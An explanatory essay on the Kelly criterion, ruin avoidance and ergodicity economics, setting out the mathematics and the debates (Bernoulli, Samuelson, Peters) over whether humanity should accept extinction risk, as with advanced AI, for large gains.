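# Kelly betting, ruin avoidance and ergodicity as models for civilizational risk-taking

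## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The mathematics of gambling and investment includes a theory of how much to stake when a loss can end the game. Its best-known rule is the Kelly criterion, which sets the share of a bettor's wealth to put on a favourable bet. Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery, have used this theory to ask whether humanity should accept some chance of extinction in return for a very large gain. They discuss advanced artificial intelligence most, because it might make people vastly richer but might also end the species.

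The economist Tyler Cowen posed the question simply in a January 2022 interview with Sam Bankman-Fried (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022). Bankman-Fried was then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money it has. Cowen first asked whether a Benthamite, someone who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means judging a gamble on society by its average result alone. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

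Bankman-Fried never plainly said yes to Cowen's offer. He first wanted to assume that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact, because in a shared universe people from the first Earth might have settled the second anyway, and the copy would then not double the value. Cowen granted the assumption. Bankman-Fried wondered how anyone would know that the offer was real, then agreed to take "the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked whether repeated play would not "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so and might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

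Cowen retold the exchange more bluntly in a year-end episode of Conversations with Tyler (2022), which he recorded that December after FTX had collapsed. He applied the words about feeling strongly to the game itself, but in the transcript they answer the question before it. The difference is small, because Bankman-Fried had committed himself to risk neutrality and never declined to play. Cowen thought the answer was wrong but the reasoning was "in some screwy way, internally consistent". Simple arithmetic shows why it is consistent.

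### Expected value and utility

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the present Earth counts as 1, one round of Cowen's game has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, which is 2% more than declining to play. The same calculation applies after every win, so a person who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop. Ten rounds have an expected value of about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. If two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one, a single round is worth playing until the chance of losing everything reaches 50%. That figure is the gamble's risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still justified under a given model.

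Most economists would drop the assumption that twice as much is twice as good. The classic argument comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, whose Latin paper of 1738 appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). A poor man finds a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both choices are right, the two men cannot both be maximising expected money. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a person with that function picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Concave utility rises more slowly as the amount grows. Someone with concave utility loses more utility from a loss than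 they gain from an equal win, so they turn down fair bets.

How concave, though? Economists often use a family of functions in which a single number, γ (gamma), sets the curvature. They call it CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion. For an amount c of wealth or consumption,

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

and when γ is exactly 1, where that formula would divide by zero, u(c) = ln c, the natural logarithm. Every curve in the family gives c = 1 a utility of 0. The table shows what happens above that point. Its last column gives the chance of winning that a person needs before accepting a bet that either doubles their wealth or halves it.

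| γ | u(c) | u(2) | u(4) | u(1000) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − 1 | 1 | 3 | 999 | 1/3 |
| 1 | ln c | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.91 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/c | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 2/3 |

Values are comparable only within a row, since each utility function has its own units. At γ = 0 utility is linear, so its holder is risk-neutral, as Bankman-Fried said a Benthamite should be. At γ = 1 every doubling adds 0.69, so utility rises more and more slowly but without limit. Above γ = 1 utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2 that ceiling is 1, and a single doubling achieves half of the possible gain. The ceiling matters a great deal when gains are weighed against a risk of extinction. In models of AI by the economist Charles I. Jones, logarithmic utility can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction for a large enough rise in consumption, while a γ of 2 or more makes the same models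 quite conservative. The formula does not settle what utility to assign to extinction. Both the logarithm and the γ = 2 curve fall to minus infinity at c = 0, so a modeller has to decide whether to place extinction at that point or give it a finite value.

Bernoulli wanted to solve the St. Petersburg paradox, which his cousin Nicolaus had raised in 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value (½ × 1, then ¼ × 2, then ⅛ × 4), and because the number of tosses has no limit, the total is infinite. Yet Paul has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than two ducats, and any sensible person would gladly sell his place for twenty. Bernoulli's solution was to average the logarithm of Paul's wealth, which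 makes the game worth about three ducats if Paul owns ten, four if he owns a hundred, and six if he owns a thousand. This resolves the original version, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the diminishing utility of each extra ducat. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended utility functions with a ceiling for that reason. In Cowen's game, too, the expected value depends on huge prizes with tiny probabilities, but the player can end up with nothing, whereas Paul always wins at least one ducat.

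### Many players at once, or one player for a long time

Bernoulli explained caution by what money is worth to the person who has it. Another explanation starts from what happens when a gamble repeats. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, works through the standard example in *The infamous coin toss*. Each toss of a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails.

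If a very large number of players each start with 100 dollars, then after one toss half have 150 dollars and half have 60, so the average is 105, and it keeps growing by 5% a round. This is an ensemble average, the average over many parallel copies of a process at one time. For a single player, heads then tails takes 100 dollars to 150 and then to 90, and tails then heads also ends at 90. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, which is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. Heads and tails turn up about equally often in a long game, so this is the growth rate the player experiences. It is a time average, taken over one copy of the process for a long time.

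Both figures are correct for the same coin. After 100 rounds the ensemble average is about 13,000 dollars, while a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 cents. Around 14% of players are ahead of where they began, and about one in a hundred has done as well as the average. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that almost everybody's wealth becomes negligible, while a few enormous fortunes keep the average high.

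A quantity is ergodic when its time average equals its ensemble average. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann in the 1870s and originally described physical systems. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a slightly fuller definition, in which the expected value must stay constant through time and the average along a single path must converge to it with probability one. In the coin game, the growth rate of wealth meets this definition, but wealth itself does not. The growth rate averages about −0.053, the mean of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6, whether one averages across players or along one player's history.

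Which quantity is ergodic depends on how the gamble repeats. Suppose the coin paid 50 dollars on heads and took 40 on tails every time, however much the player owned. Then the change in wealth would be ergodic, and its average of plus 5 dollars a round would be a good guide to the long run. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that a person who maximises growth over time behaves like someone with linear utility when gains and losses add, and like someone with logarithmic utility when they multiply. The logarithmic case agrees exactly with Bernoulli, whose rule for two equally likely outcomes was to multiply them and take the square root. For a player with 100 dollars, he would have valued one toss of Peters's coin at √(150 × 60) = 94.9 dollars, the same 5% loss. Bernoulli's derivation starts from what people care about and the 2018 paper's from repetition, and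 much of the later argument is about which derivation, if either, still works when the stake is humanity.

The coin is a poor model of extinction in one respect, because its players never reach zero. A player with 52 cents can still, with luck, recover. Ruin, which mathematicians also call an absorbing state, is a state from which the process cannot continue or recover. Cowen's game multiplies the world by 2 or by 0, and after a 0, any number of doublings still leaves zero. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* gives absorbing states as an example of what breaks ergodicity.

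The last term is hazard, the probability of ruin per round or per year, given survival so far. In Cowen's game the hazard is 49% in every round. This differs from the probability, calculated before the game starts, that the world ends in a particular round. For the third round that probability is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 13%, because most games end before then.

### What makes a gamble civilizational

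Ordinary advice about risk assumes that somebody is outside the gamble, or that part of one's wealth is. Bernoulli's two merchants have both. Caius is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink, and the only insurance available costs 800 rubles. The price looks outrageous to him because the expected loss is only 500 rubles. Bernoulli calculated that Caius should pay it anyway unless he has more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles would gain by selling the cover. Both sides gain because the risk moves to someone who can absorb it. The other merchant, Sempronius, has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats to bring across a sea where one ship in ten is lost. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he splits them between two. With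 more ships, the figure rises towards their expected value of 7,200.

A gamble is civilizational when neither remedy is available. Everyone shares a single stake, so nobody's good luck makes up for anyone else's bad luck. No lender or insurer outside humanity can cover the loss, and nobody would be left to start again. Peters and Gell-Mann allow that expected values can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but humanity knows of no other civilizations to share with. They also object to treating a gamble as if nothing came after it: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again."

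Bankruptcy is a weak analogy for this kind of loss, and Bernoulli's definition of wealth helps show why. He counted a person's ability to earn, even by begging, as part of their wealth, so nobody has nothing "unless he starves to death". A bankrupt trader is therefore still above zero, while an extinct species is at zero. Bernoulli also wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune acts like a simpleton, however great the possible gain. But that judgment depends on his assumption that utility is logarithmic, and a person with linear utility has no reason to accept it.

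### Five positions

Writers who apply these ideas to humanity disagree about what value extinction should have in the model, whether humanity faces the gamble once or many times, and whether a civilization can know the odds and stake only part of itself. Their answers fall into five positions.

1. Maximise long-run growth: stake the fraction of wealth that makes its expected logarithm as large as possible, as the Kelly criterion prescribes.
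2. Follow time averages: judge a gamble by what happens along one path through time, since a civilization cannot draw on the winnings of its parallel copies.
3. Never risk ruin: set a strict limit on the chance of extinction, and let no gain buy an exception.
4. Weigh the gamble by the curvature of utility: work out how much better life could still get for people who are already well off, and set that against what extinction would destroy.
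5. Take the gamble: value futures in proportion to how much good they contain, count the hazard of standing still, and go ahead whenever the expected value is higher.

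## Maximise long-run growth: the Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, developed the Kelly criterion while looking for a practical meaning for the amount of information that a noisy line carries. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that reports baseball results before they become public. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler should stake everything on each game, doubling the money each time. If the wire sometimes errs, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who does so "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely". Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest.

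### Deriving the rule

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b for every 1 staked, while a loss takes the whole stake. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth each time. A win then multiplies wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets, with W wins and L losses, a gambler who began with V₀ has

Vₙ = V₀ × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L.

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average growth per bet:

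(1/n) ln(Vₙ/V₀) = (W/n) ln(1 + bf) + (L/n) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, the share of bets won approaches p as the game goes on, with probability one. The right-hand side therefore approaches the long-run growth rate,

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from a single bet. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth one bet at a time therefore maximises growth over the whole game.

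The best f is the point where g stops rising. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

The derivative of g decreases as the staked fraction rises, so g has a single peak. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the bet's expected profit is zero or negative, and the gambler should stake nothing.

For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, b is 1, so the best stake is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of wealth. The table compares this stake with others and gives wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

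| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Mean after 20 bets | Median after 20 bets | Median after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.19 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 4.66 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 38.3 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who stakes 40% slowly loses money, even though every bet is in their favour. The break-even stake is about 38.9%. Wealth eventually grows without limit below that stake and shrinks towards zero above it.

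A gambler who maximises mean wealth instead would stake everything, because the mean rises with the stake all the way to 100%. Someone who stakes everything for 20 rounds has a mean wealth of about 38 times the starting money, but only about a one in 27,000 chance of survival. As in Peters's coin game, rare fortunes keep the mean high, because a survivor holds more than a million times the starting money.

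In a long game, the stake with the highest growth rate also gives the highest median wealth. The logarithm of wealth is a sum of many independent terms, so over a long game its distribution approaches a bell curve, whose median equals its mean. Taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank, so median wealth is about e^(n × g(f)) times the starting wealth.

Kelly proved that the highest achievable growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, and a gambler who stakes 20% of their money on each game doubles it about 0.029 times per game, or once every 34 games.

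### Why the stake is never everything

At f = 1, a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the growth rate is minus infinity however unlikely the loss. Under the formula, the best stake rises towards p as the prize b grows but never passes it, so a gambler with a 99% chance of winning an unlimited prize would still hold back at least 1% of their money. The finance scholar William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that a Kelly gambler who never borrows and whose money is infinitely divisible cannot go bankrupt.

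A Kelly bettor stakes very little on long shots. In Ziemba's lottery example, a player who picks unpopular numbers has an expected profit of 82.7% per ticket. Most of that profit comes from prizes the player will almost never win, so someone with $10 million should buy only 65 one-dollar tickets.

Kelly showed that when the bookmaker takes no cut, a gambler maximises long-run growth by dividing all the money among the possible results in proportion to their probabilities, whatever odds are on offer. A horse with a one-in-ten chance of winning gets a tenth of the money. The gambler therefore always has some money on the winner.

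### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly proved that in an endless game, a gambler who always bets the best fixed fraction of his wealth will, with probability one, get ahead of anyone betting a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. He left open whether a rival who varied the fraction during the game could do better.

The statistician Leo Breiman answered that question in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). He compared the Kelly gambler with rivals who may base each stake on everything that has happened so far. He proved that, as a target fortune becomes very large, no rival reaches it in fewer bets on average than the Kelly gambler (given a technical condition on the payoffs). He also proved that, with probability one, the wealth of any essentially different rival shrinks to nothing relative to the Kelly gambler's. A rival is "essentially different" if their shortfalls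 in expected log growth, added up over all bets, are infinite. This includes someone who always stakes 10% on the 60% bet, since they fall about half a percentage point short every time, but not someone who experiments for a hundred bets and then switches to the Kelly stake of 20%, since they have no further shortfalls after the switch.

*Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends these results to a wider class of bets. It also shows that, after any number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's is at most 1. For the gambler who stakes everything for 20 rounds, this ratio is exactly 1, even though their mean wealth is more than 17 times the Kelly gambler's. If they win all 20 bets, which has a chance of about one in 27,000, they have about 27,000 times as much as the Kelly gambler, and otherwise they have nothing.

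*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be very long for risky ventures, and moderate when risk is low. With the 60% bet, someone who stakes 20% needs roughly a thousand bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%. Breiman also studied gamblers who have a fixed number of tosses to reach a target, and their best strategy differs from Kelly betting. For example, a gambler who must double their money on the next toss has to stake all of it.

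### The case for applying the rule to humanity

A civilization resembles Kelly's gambler in that it reinvests much of what it gains, its gains and losses compound, and it has no planned last round. If the comparison holds, the Kelly rule allows it to take large risks. It could stake a fifth of everything it owns on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, lose, and carry on with the remaining four fifths. That would be a bigger risk than most governments have ever taken on an energy programme or an economic reform.

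If Cowen's game allowed partial stakes, the Kelly stake would be 2% of the world per round, giving growth of about 0.02% a round. But the game as Cowen described it allows only stakes of 100% or nothing, so a growth-maximiser would refuse to play, even if the chance of winning rose from 51% to 99% or the prize from two Earths to a million.

The Kelly criterion gives a principled line between boldness and recklessness without requiring agreement on how much a larger future would be worth. After FTX collapsed, the writer Sarah Constantin drew a similar line in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. She defended ordinary risk-taking, such as founding a company with a 20% chance of great success, but objected to a policy of betting everything until it is lost. A civilization that keeps taking all-or-nothing gambles, each with the same chance of extinction, will go extinct with probability one,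 so a civilization that refuses them and faces no other threat of extinction will eventually be ahead with probability one.

The last condition is demanding. If standing still also carries some chance of extinction, every option has a growth rate of minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them. The rule also forbids a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction as firmly as a one-in-two risk. Kelly wrote that the theory requires the gambler to be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount staked, and an all-or-nothing gamble fails the second requirement.

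### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but thought they did not support the advice. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that the Kelly strategy makes it "virtually certain" that a gambler will end a long game richer than a rival. But he denied that this makes it the best strategy, or even a good approximation to the best, for any finite number of bets, however large. He made the same point in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He granted at the outset there that the Kelly gambler will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

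His letters to Ziemba give the example of three savers who can divide their money between cash and a stock. Each period, the stock is equally likely to turn a dollar into four dollars or 25 cents. Dick, the Kelly investor, has logarithmic utility and keeps half his money in the stock. Tom is less averse to risk (his utility is the square root of wealth, a γ of ½) and keeps all his money in the stock. Harriet has a γ of 2 and keeps only two ninths of hers there. Dick's typical wealth grows by 25% a period, Harriet's by 18% and Tom's not at all, so Dick will almost surely end up ahead of both.

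Harriet would still be wrong to copy him. With a γ of 2, she wants the average of 1/wealth to be as low as possible. Dick's plan multiplies wealth by 2.5 or 0.625 each period, so it multiplies 1/wealth by 0.4 or 1.6. These average exactly 1, and the average stays at 1 after any number of periods. By her own standards, Dick's plan is worth no more than leaving everything in cash, although it will almost surely make her much richer. Ten periods of her own plan are worth as much to her as a certain 2.9-fold rise in wealth. Long losing runs are rare and hardly affect median wealth, but they dominate the average of 1/wealth. For Tom, the rare winning runs matter most, and he would also lose by copying Dick.

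The three do not converge as the investment period grows. Alexis Akira Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows this for a fund whose price moves continuously. An investor with CRRA utility should hold a share (μ − r)/(γσ²) of their wealth in the fund, where μ is its expected return, r the safe interest rate and σ the fund's volatility. This share depends on γ but not on the length of the investment, and growth maximisation is the special case in which γ is 1. In a passage that Toda quotes from *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (a 1972 working paper, published in 1974), Merton and Samuelson wrote that the law of large numbers had misled various writers into hoping that the logarithm could replace any other utility function in the long run.

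A planner for humanity with Harriet's preferences would find the Kelly stake too large, even for losses that civilization could survive. One with Tom's square-root utility would accept some bets that risk everything, such as a bet that would either double the world's wealth or lose all of it, if the chance of winning exceeded about 71%. Samuelson also considered utility functions that have an upper limit and are finite at zero wealth. These could describe a species that can only become so well off, and whose extinction would be terrible but not infinitely bad. No fixed stake is then optimal. The best strategy is usually to take more risk than the Kelly gambler at low wealth and less at high wealth, so such a civilization should become more careful as it grows richer.

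### The defenders' reply

Ziemba concedes most of this. He agrees that the Kelly strategy maximises only logarithmic utility, and says that its supporters never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that it can lead to heavy losses, and illustrates this with a simulation from his earlier work with Donald Hausch. Gamblers started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 Kelly bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 runs the median final wealth was 17,269 dollars, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting money. But 130 runs ended with no more than the starting money, and the worst ended with 18 dollars.

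He defends long-run growth as a reasonable goal in its own right, and one that successful investors have pursued. He quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on two portfolios, P and Q, where P has the higher expected log return. With probability one, P eventually stays ahead of Q forever, so "surely one can say P does better than Q in the long run". Markowitz added that this does not oblige an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon to choose P. He also traced the disagreement between the two camps to an assumption about utility. The Kelly strategy becomes optimal in the long run if an investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, but if it depends on final wealth, the strategy does not even approach the best result as the game lengthens.

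The reply is stronger for humanity than for a saver, since a species has no retirement date. It is weaker in another respect, because people live and consume along the way, and a generation in the middle of a long losing run gets no benefit from the recovery. Few people would say that a civilization's growth rate is what ultimately matters to them.

### Does Kelly assume logarithmic utility or produce it?

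Bankman-Fried said he would bet more than the Kelly stake because the Kelly criterion assumes logarithmic utility and his own was closer to linear. In a 2020 Twitter thread that Constantin quotes, he imagined someone with $100,000 who gets one chance at a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000.

Constantin replied that he had misunderstood where the criterion comes from. It follows from repeated, independent bets with a bankroll that can run out, and from caring about the long-run total. The logarithm appears because wealth multiplies, regardless of how the gambler feels about money. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* also argues that Kelly is about repeated bets, though its author later added the "(just)" to the title. Kelly himself wrote that his gambler's reason for using the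 logarithm had nothing to do with the value placed on money.

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued the opposite, that Kelly *is* just about logarithmic utility. Constantin quotes the calculation behind his view. When bets are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Someone with linear utility wants the highest expected money at the end of the game, so they should maximise expected money at every step. That means staking everything every time rather than the Kelly fraction, however many bets there are.

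Both derivations can be right because the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken. At any finite length n, an unbroken winning streak on the 60% bet has a positive probability, 0.6^n, and a prize of 2^n, so the mean is 1.2^n and keeps growing. The probability reaches zero only in an endless game, where the gambler is broke with probability one. Constantin had explained the growing mean by saying that endless winning streaks have zero probability but still count towards the expected value. A reader pointed out that events with zero probability add nothing to an average. *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*, written in reply to Demski, also relies on the order of two limits, with one order leading to Kelly betting and the other to staking everything.

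Constantin also overstated two consequences. She wrote that Kelly gives the best result at every percentile, but this holds only as the game becomes very long. After 20 rounds of the 60% bet, the 99th-percentile gambler has about 11 times the starting money with a 20% stake and about 66 times with a 40% stake. Betting more than Kelly also does not always lead to ruin. With a 30% stake on the same bet, typical wealth still grows by about 1.5% a round. If Bankman-Fried could repeat his 10,000-to-one bet, even staking half his money each time would make his typical wealth grow, though more slowly than the Kelly stake would.

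The derivation needs no utility function, but it assumes the gambler judges strategies by what happens with probability one in an endless game. A person with linear utility can follow every step and still reject that standard. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. Bankman-Fried's example was a bet offered once, which Kelly's derivation doesn't cover.

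Constantin also argued, without relying on Kelly, that large donations have diminishing returns. A donor funds the best projects first, so two billion dollars does less than twice as much good as one billion. This gives a philanthropist good reason to be careful with a fortune. The argument is weaker in Cowen's game, where the prize is a complete second Earth and Bankman-Fried had already confirmed that it would count in full.

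She also suggested treating sufficiently improbable events as impossible, so that people could maximise expected value without betting on endless winning streaks. The threshold would have to be very high to protect a civilization. A civilization that ignored every chance below one in a million could still commit itself to twenty rounds of Cowen's game, which it would have about a 1.4 in a million chance of surviving. Any threshold low enough to allow ordinary decisions would also allow a single round, which has a 51% chance of success.

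## Follow the average over time: ergodicity economics

Kelly's gambler maximises growth because the bets repeat and the money compounds. Ole Peters and his colleagues have built a general theory of choice, called ergodicity economics, on the same idea. A person lives through only one sequence of events, so an average over all the ways a gamble could go mostly covers outcomes that person will never experience. Peters (2019) argued in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that economists had wrongly used this average as a guide to what happens to an individual over time, and that many of their puzzles disappear once they stop. The theory bears on extinction because humanity also lives through only one history.

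The theory replaces the average outcome with the growth rate along a single path. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) gives the decision axiom from Peters and Alexander Adamou's textbook of the same year, that people "seek to maximize the time-average growth rate" of their capital. Peters and Adamou assume that people want fast growth and do not prove that they should. They then derive which choices follow from that aim, and these depend on how wealth changes from one moment to the next.

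### From the dynamics to a utility function

In expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function describes a person's attitude to risk. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou instead derive that shape from the dynamics, the rule by which wealth changes over time. Their decision-maker prefers one process to another if its probability of being ahead approaches 1 as time passes. To calculate which process that is, they look for a function v(x) of wealth x whose changes follow the same probabilities at every moment, however rich the person has become. They call v the ergodicity transformation because its rate of change is ergodic, which means that the expected rate of change equals the long-run average.

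When wealth x moves continuously, finding v takes one step of calculus. Suppose the random part of each movement in x has a typical size b(x). A small change in x changes v by v′(x) times as much, so the random part of v's movement has size v′(x) × b(x). That product must be the same at every level of wealth, so v′(x) must be proportional to 1/b(x).

| Typical size of random changes | Transformation v(x) | γ |
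|---|---|---|
| Same at all levels of wealth (additive) | x | 0 |
| Proportional to √x | √x | ½ |
| Proportional to x (multiplicative) | ln x | 1 |
| Proportional to x² | −1/x | 2 |

Every curve in the CRRA family therefore matches some kind of dynamics. Peters and Adamou also read the table from right to left. An economist would say that someone with a γ of 2 strongly dislikes risk, while Peters and Adamou would say that the person acts as if doubling their wealth would quadruple the size of the shocks to it. They can even account for people who seek risk. If shocks shrink as wealth grows, a rich person tends to stay rich, and taking chances to become rich makes wealth grow faster.

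Maximising expected utility and maximising growth lead to identical choices if a person's utility function equals v, but can lead to opposite choices if it doesn't. Someone with linear utility keeps accepting Peters's coin toss, even though their wealth, and so their utility, almost surely shrinks in the long run. Peters and Adamou sum this up in the phrase "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". The apparent contradiction is just the difference between the mean and the typical outcome.

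The transformation does not always exist, because the average drift of wealth must also fit the size of the shocks. This condition holds for someone whose whole wealth is in a stock fund, but not for someone who also has a fixed salary, because the salary adds the same amount at every level of wealth while the shocks grow with wealth. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for a worker without savings and multiplicative dynamics for someone with large investments, but many people have both a salary and savings.

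Extinction fits even less well. Once wealth reaches zero and stays there, every function of it stops changing, so no function's changes can follow the same probabilities before and after. The criterion of being ahead after a long enough wait needs no transformation, but it often gives no answer here. Suppose humanity plays one round of Cowen's game and whatever is left then grows at the normal rate. Humanity then has a 51% chance of being permanently ahead and a 49% chance of being permanently behind, however long we wait. Like Kelly's rule, the criterion rules out endless play when standing still is perfectly safe, but it cannot rank the options when all of them carry a steady hazard. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledged a related limit when they wrote that they had not developed their methods for a coin toss after which the player drops dead.

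The choice of dynamics also matters more for a civilization than the slogan about living one path suggests. Suppose a civilization spreads through space at a constant speed, so that its territory grows with the cube of time. Taking the cube root of territory gives a steady growth rate, and this function is equivalent to CRRA utility with a γ of 2/3. Because it is finite at zero, applying it to a one-off gamble that either doubles the territory or ends the civilization would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 21%. Peters and Adamou could object that their result does not cover processes that can end. Still, living only once does not imply an infinite penalty for reaching zero, which comes from the assumption that wealth multiplies.

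### The Copenhagen experiments

The theory makes the unusually exact prediction that the same person should act as if γ were 0 when gains and losses add and 1 when they multiply. Under the usual version of expected utility theory, γ can differ between people but should not change with the dynamics.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched nine images repeatedly change their wealth until they had learned what each image did. On one day every image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other every image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles,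 each a fair coin toss between two images, without seeing the results. At the end of each day the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied them, and let the participants keep the money.

The estimated γ was higher on the multiplicative day for every participant. The average rise was 1.001 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), compared with a predicted rise of 1. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The raw choices clearly support only the prediction for the multiplicative day. Linear and logarithmic utility favor different gambles in 25 of the 312 choices. In those choices, participants picked the gamble favored by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day. On the additive day they split almost evenly, although the prediction was that they would lean towards linear utility.

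A larger replication, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026 with Peters among its authors. The team registered the design and analysis in advance and analysed 58 participants. This time the screen always showed current wealth, each result took effect at once, and the payment was proportional to final wealth. The group's γ was 0.10 under additive dynamics (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics (0.66 to 1.46), and all 58 participants had a higher γ under multiplicative dynamics. Personality still played a part, since people who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

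Other evidence is more mixed. According to Skjold and colleagues, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found the shift towards caution only when people had to decide quickly. In an earlier game by Haghani and Dewey, players chose what share of their money to bet on each round. They bet about 15% on average, when 20% would have given the fastest growth, but the bets varied widely. γ is also hard to measure. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023) simulated players with different utility functions and found that they made the same choices once they were rich enough. Skjold and colleagues used controls to keep wealth within a range where choices were still informative.

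These results are good evidence that people notice whether gains compound and adjust within minutes. They are much weaker evidence about civilizational risk. Nobody in either experiment could lose their own money, and even the worst image in the 2026 study left a player with 43% of their wealth, so nobody faced ruin in the multiplicative session. People's behaviour also does not settle what a government ought to do. The additive results count against a general lesson of caution, because the growth-maximising policy in that setting was to ignore risk, and people came close to doing so according to the fitted estimates.

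### What economists object to

Peters's main criticism in his 2019 article was that expected utility theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) deny this in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. Expected utility ranks probability distributions, even for one person making one choice. The average need not be an outcome that anyone can receive, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which no single roll can produce. The standard justifications, such as the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, require preferences to be consistent with one another and do not involve averages over time or over people.

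They are right about this. Peters and Adamou reply that there is no obvious reason to base choices on a number nobody experiences, and they offer the growth criterion as an alternative foundation. But the growth criterion, unlike the consistency axioms, does not apply to a person who will never gamble again. The axioms do not specify which utility function to use, and ergodicity economics does so for anyone who wants fast growth and knows the dynamics.

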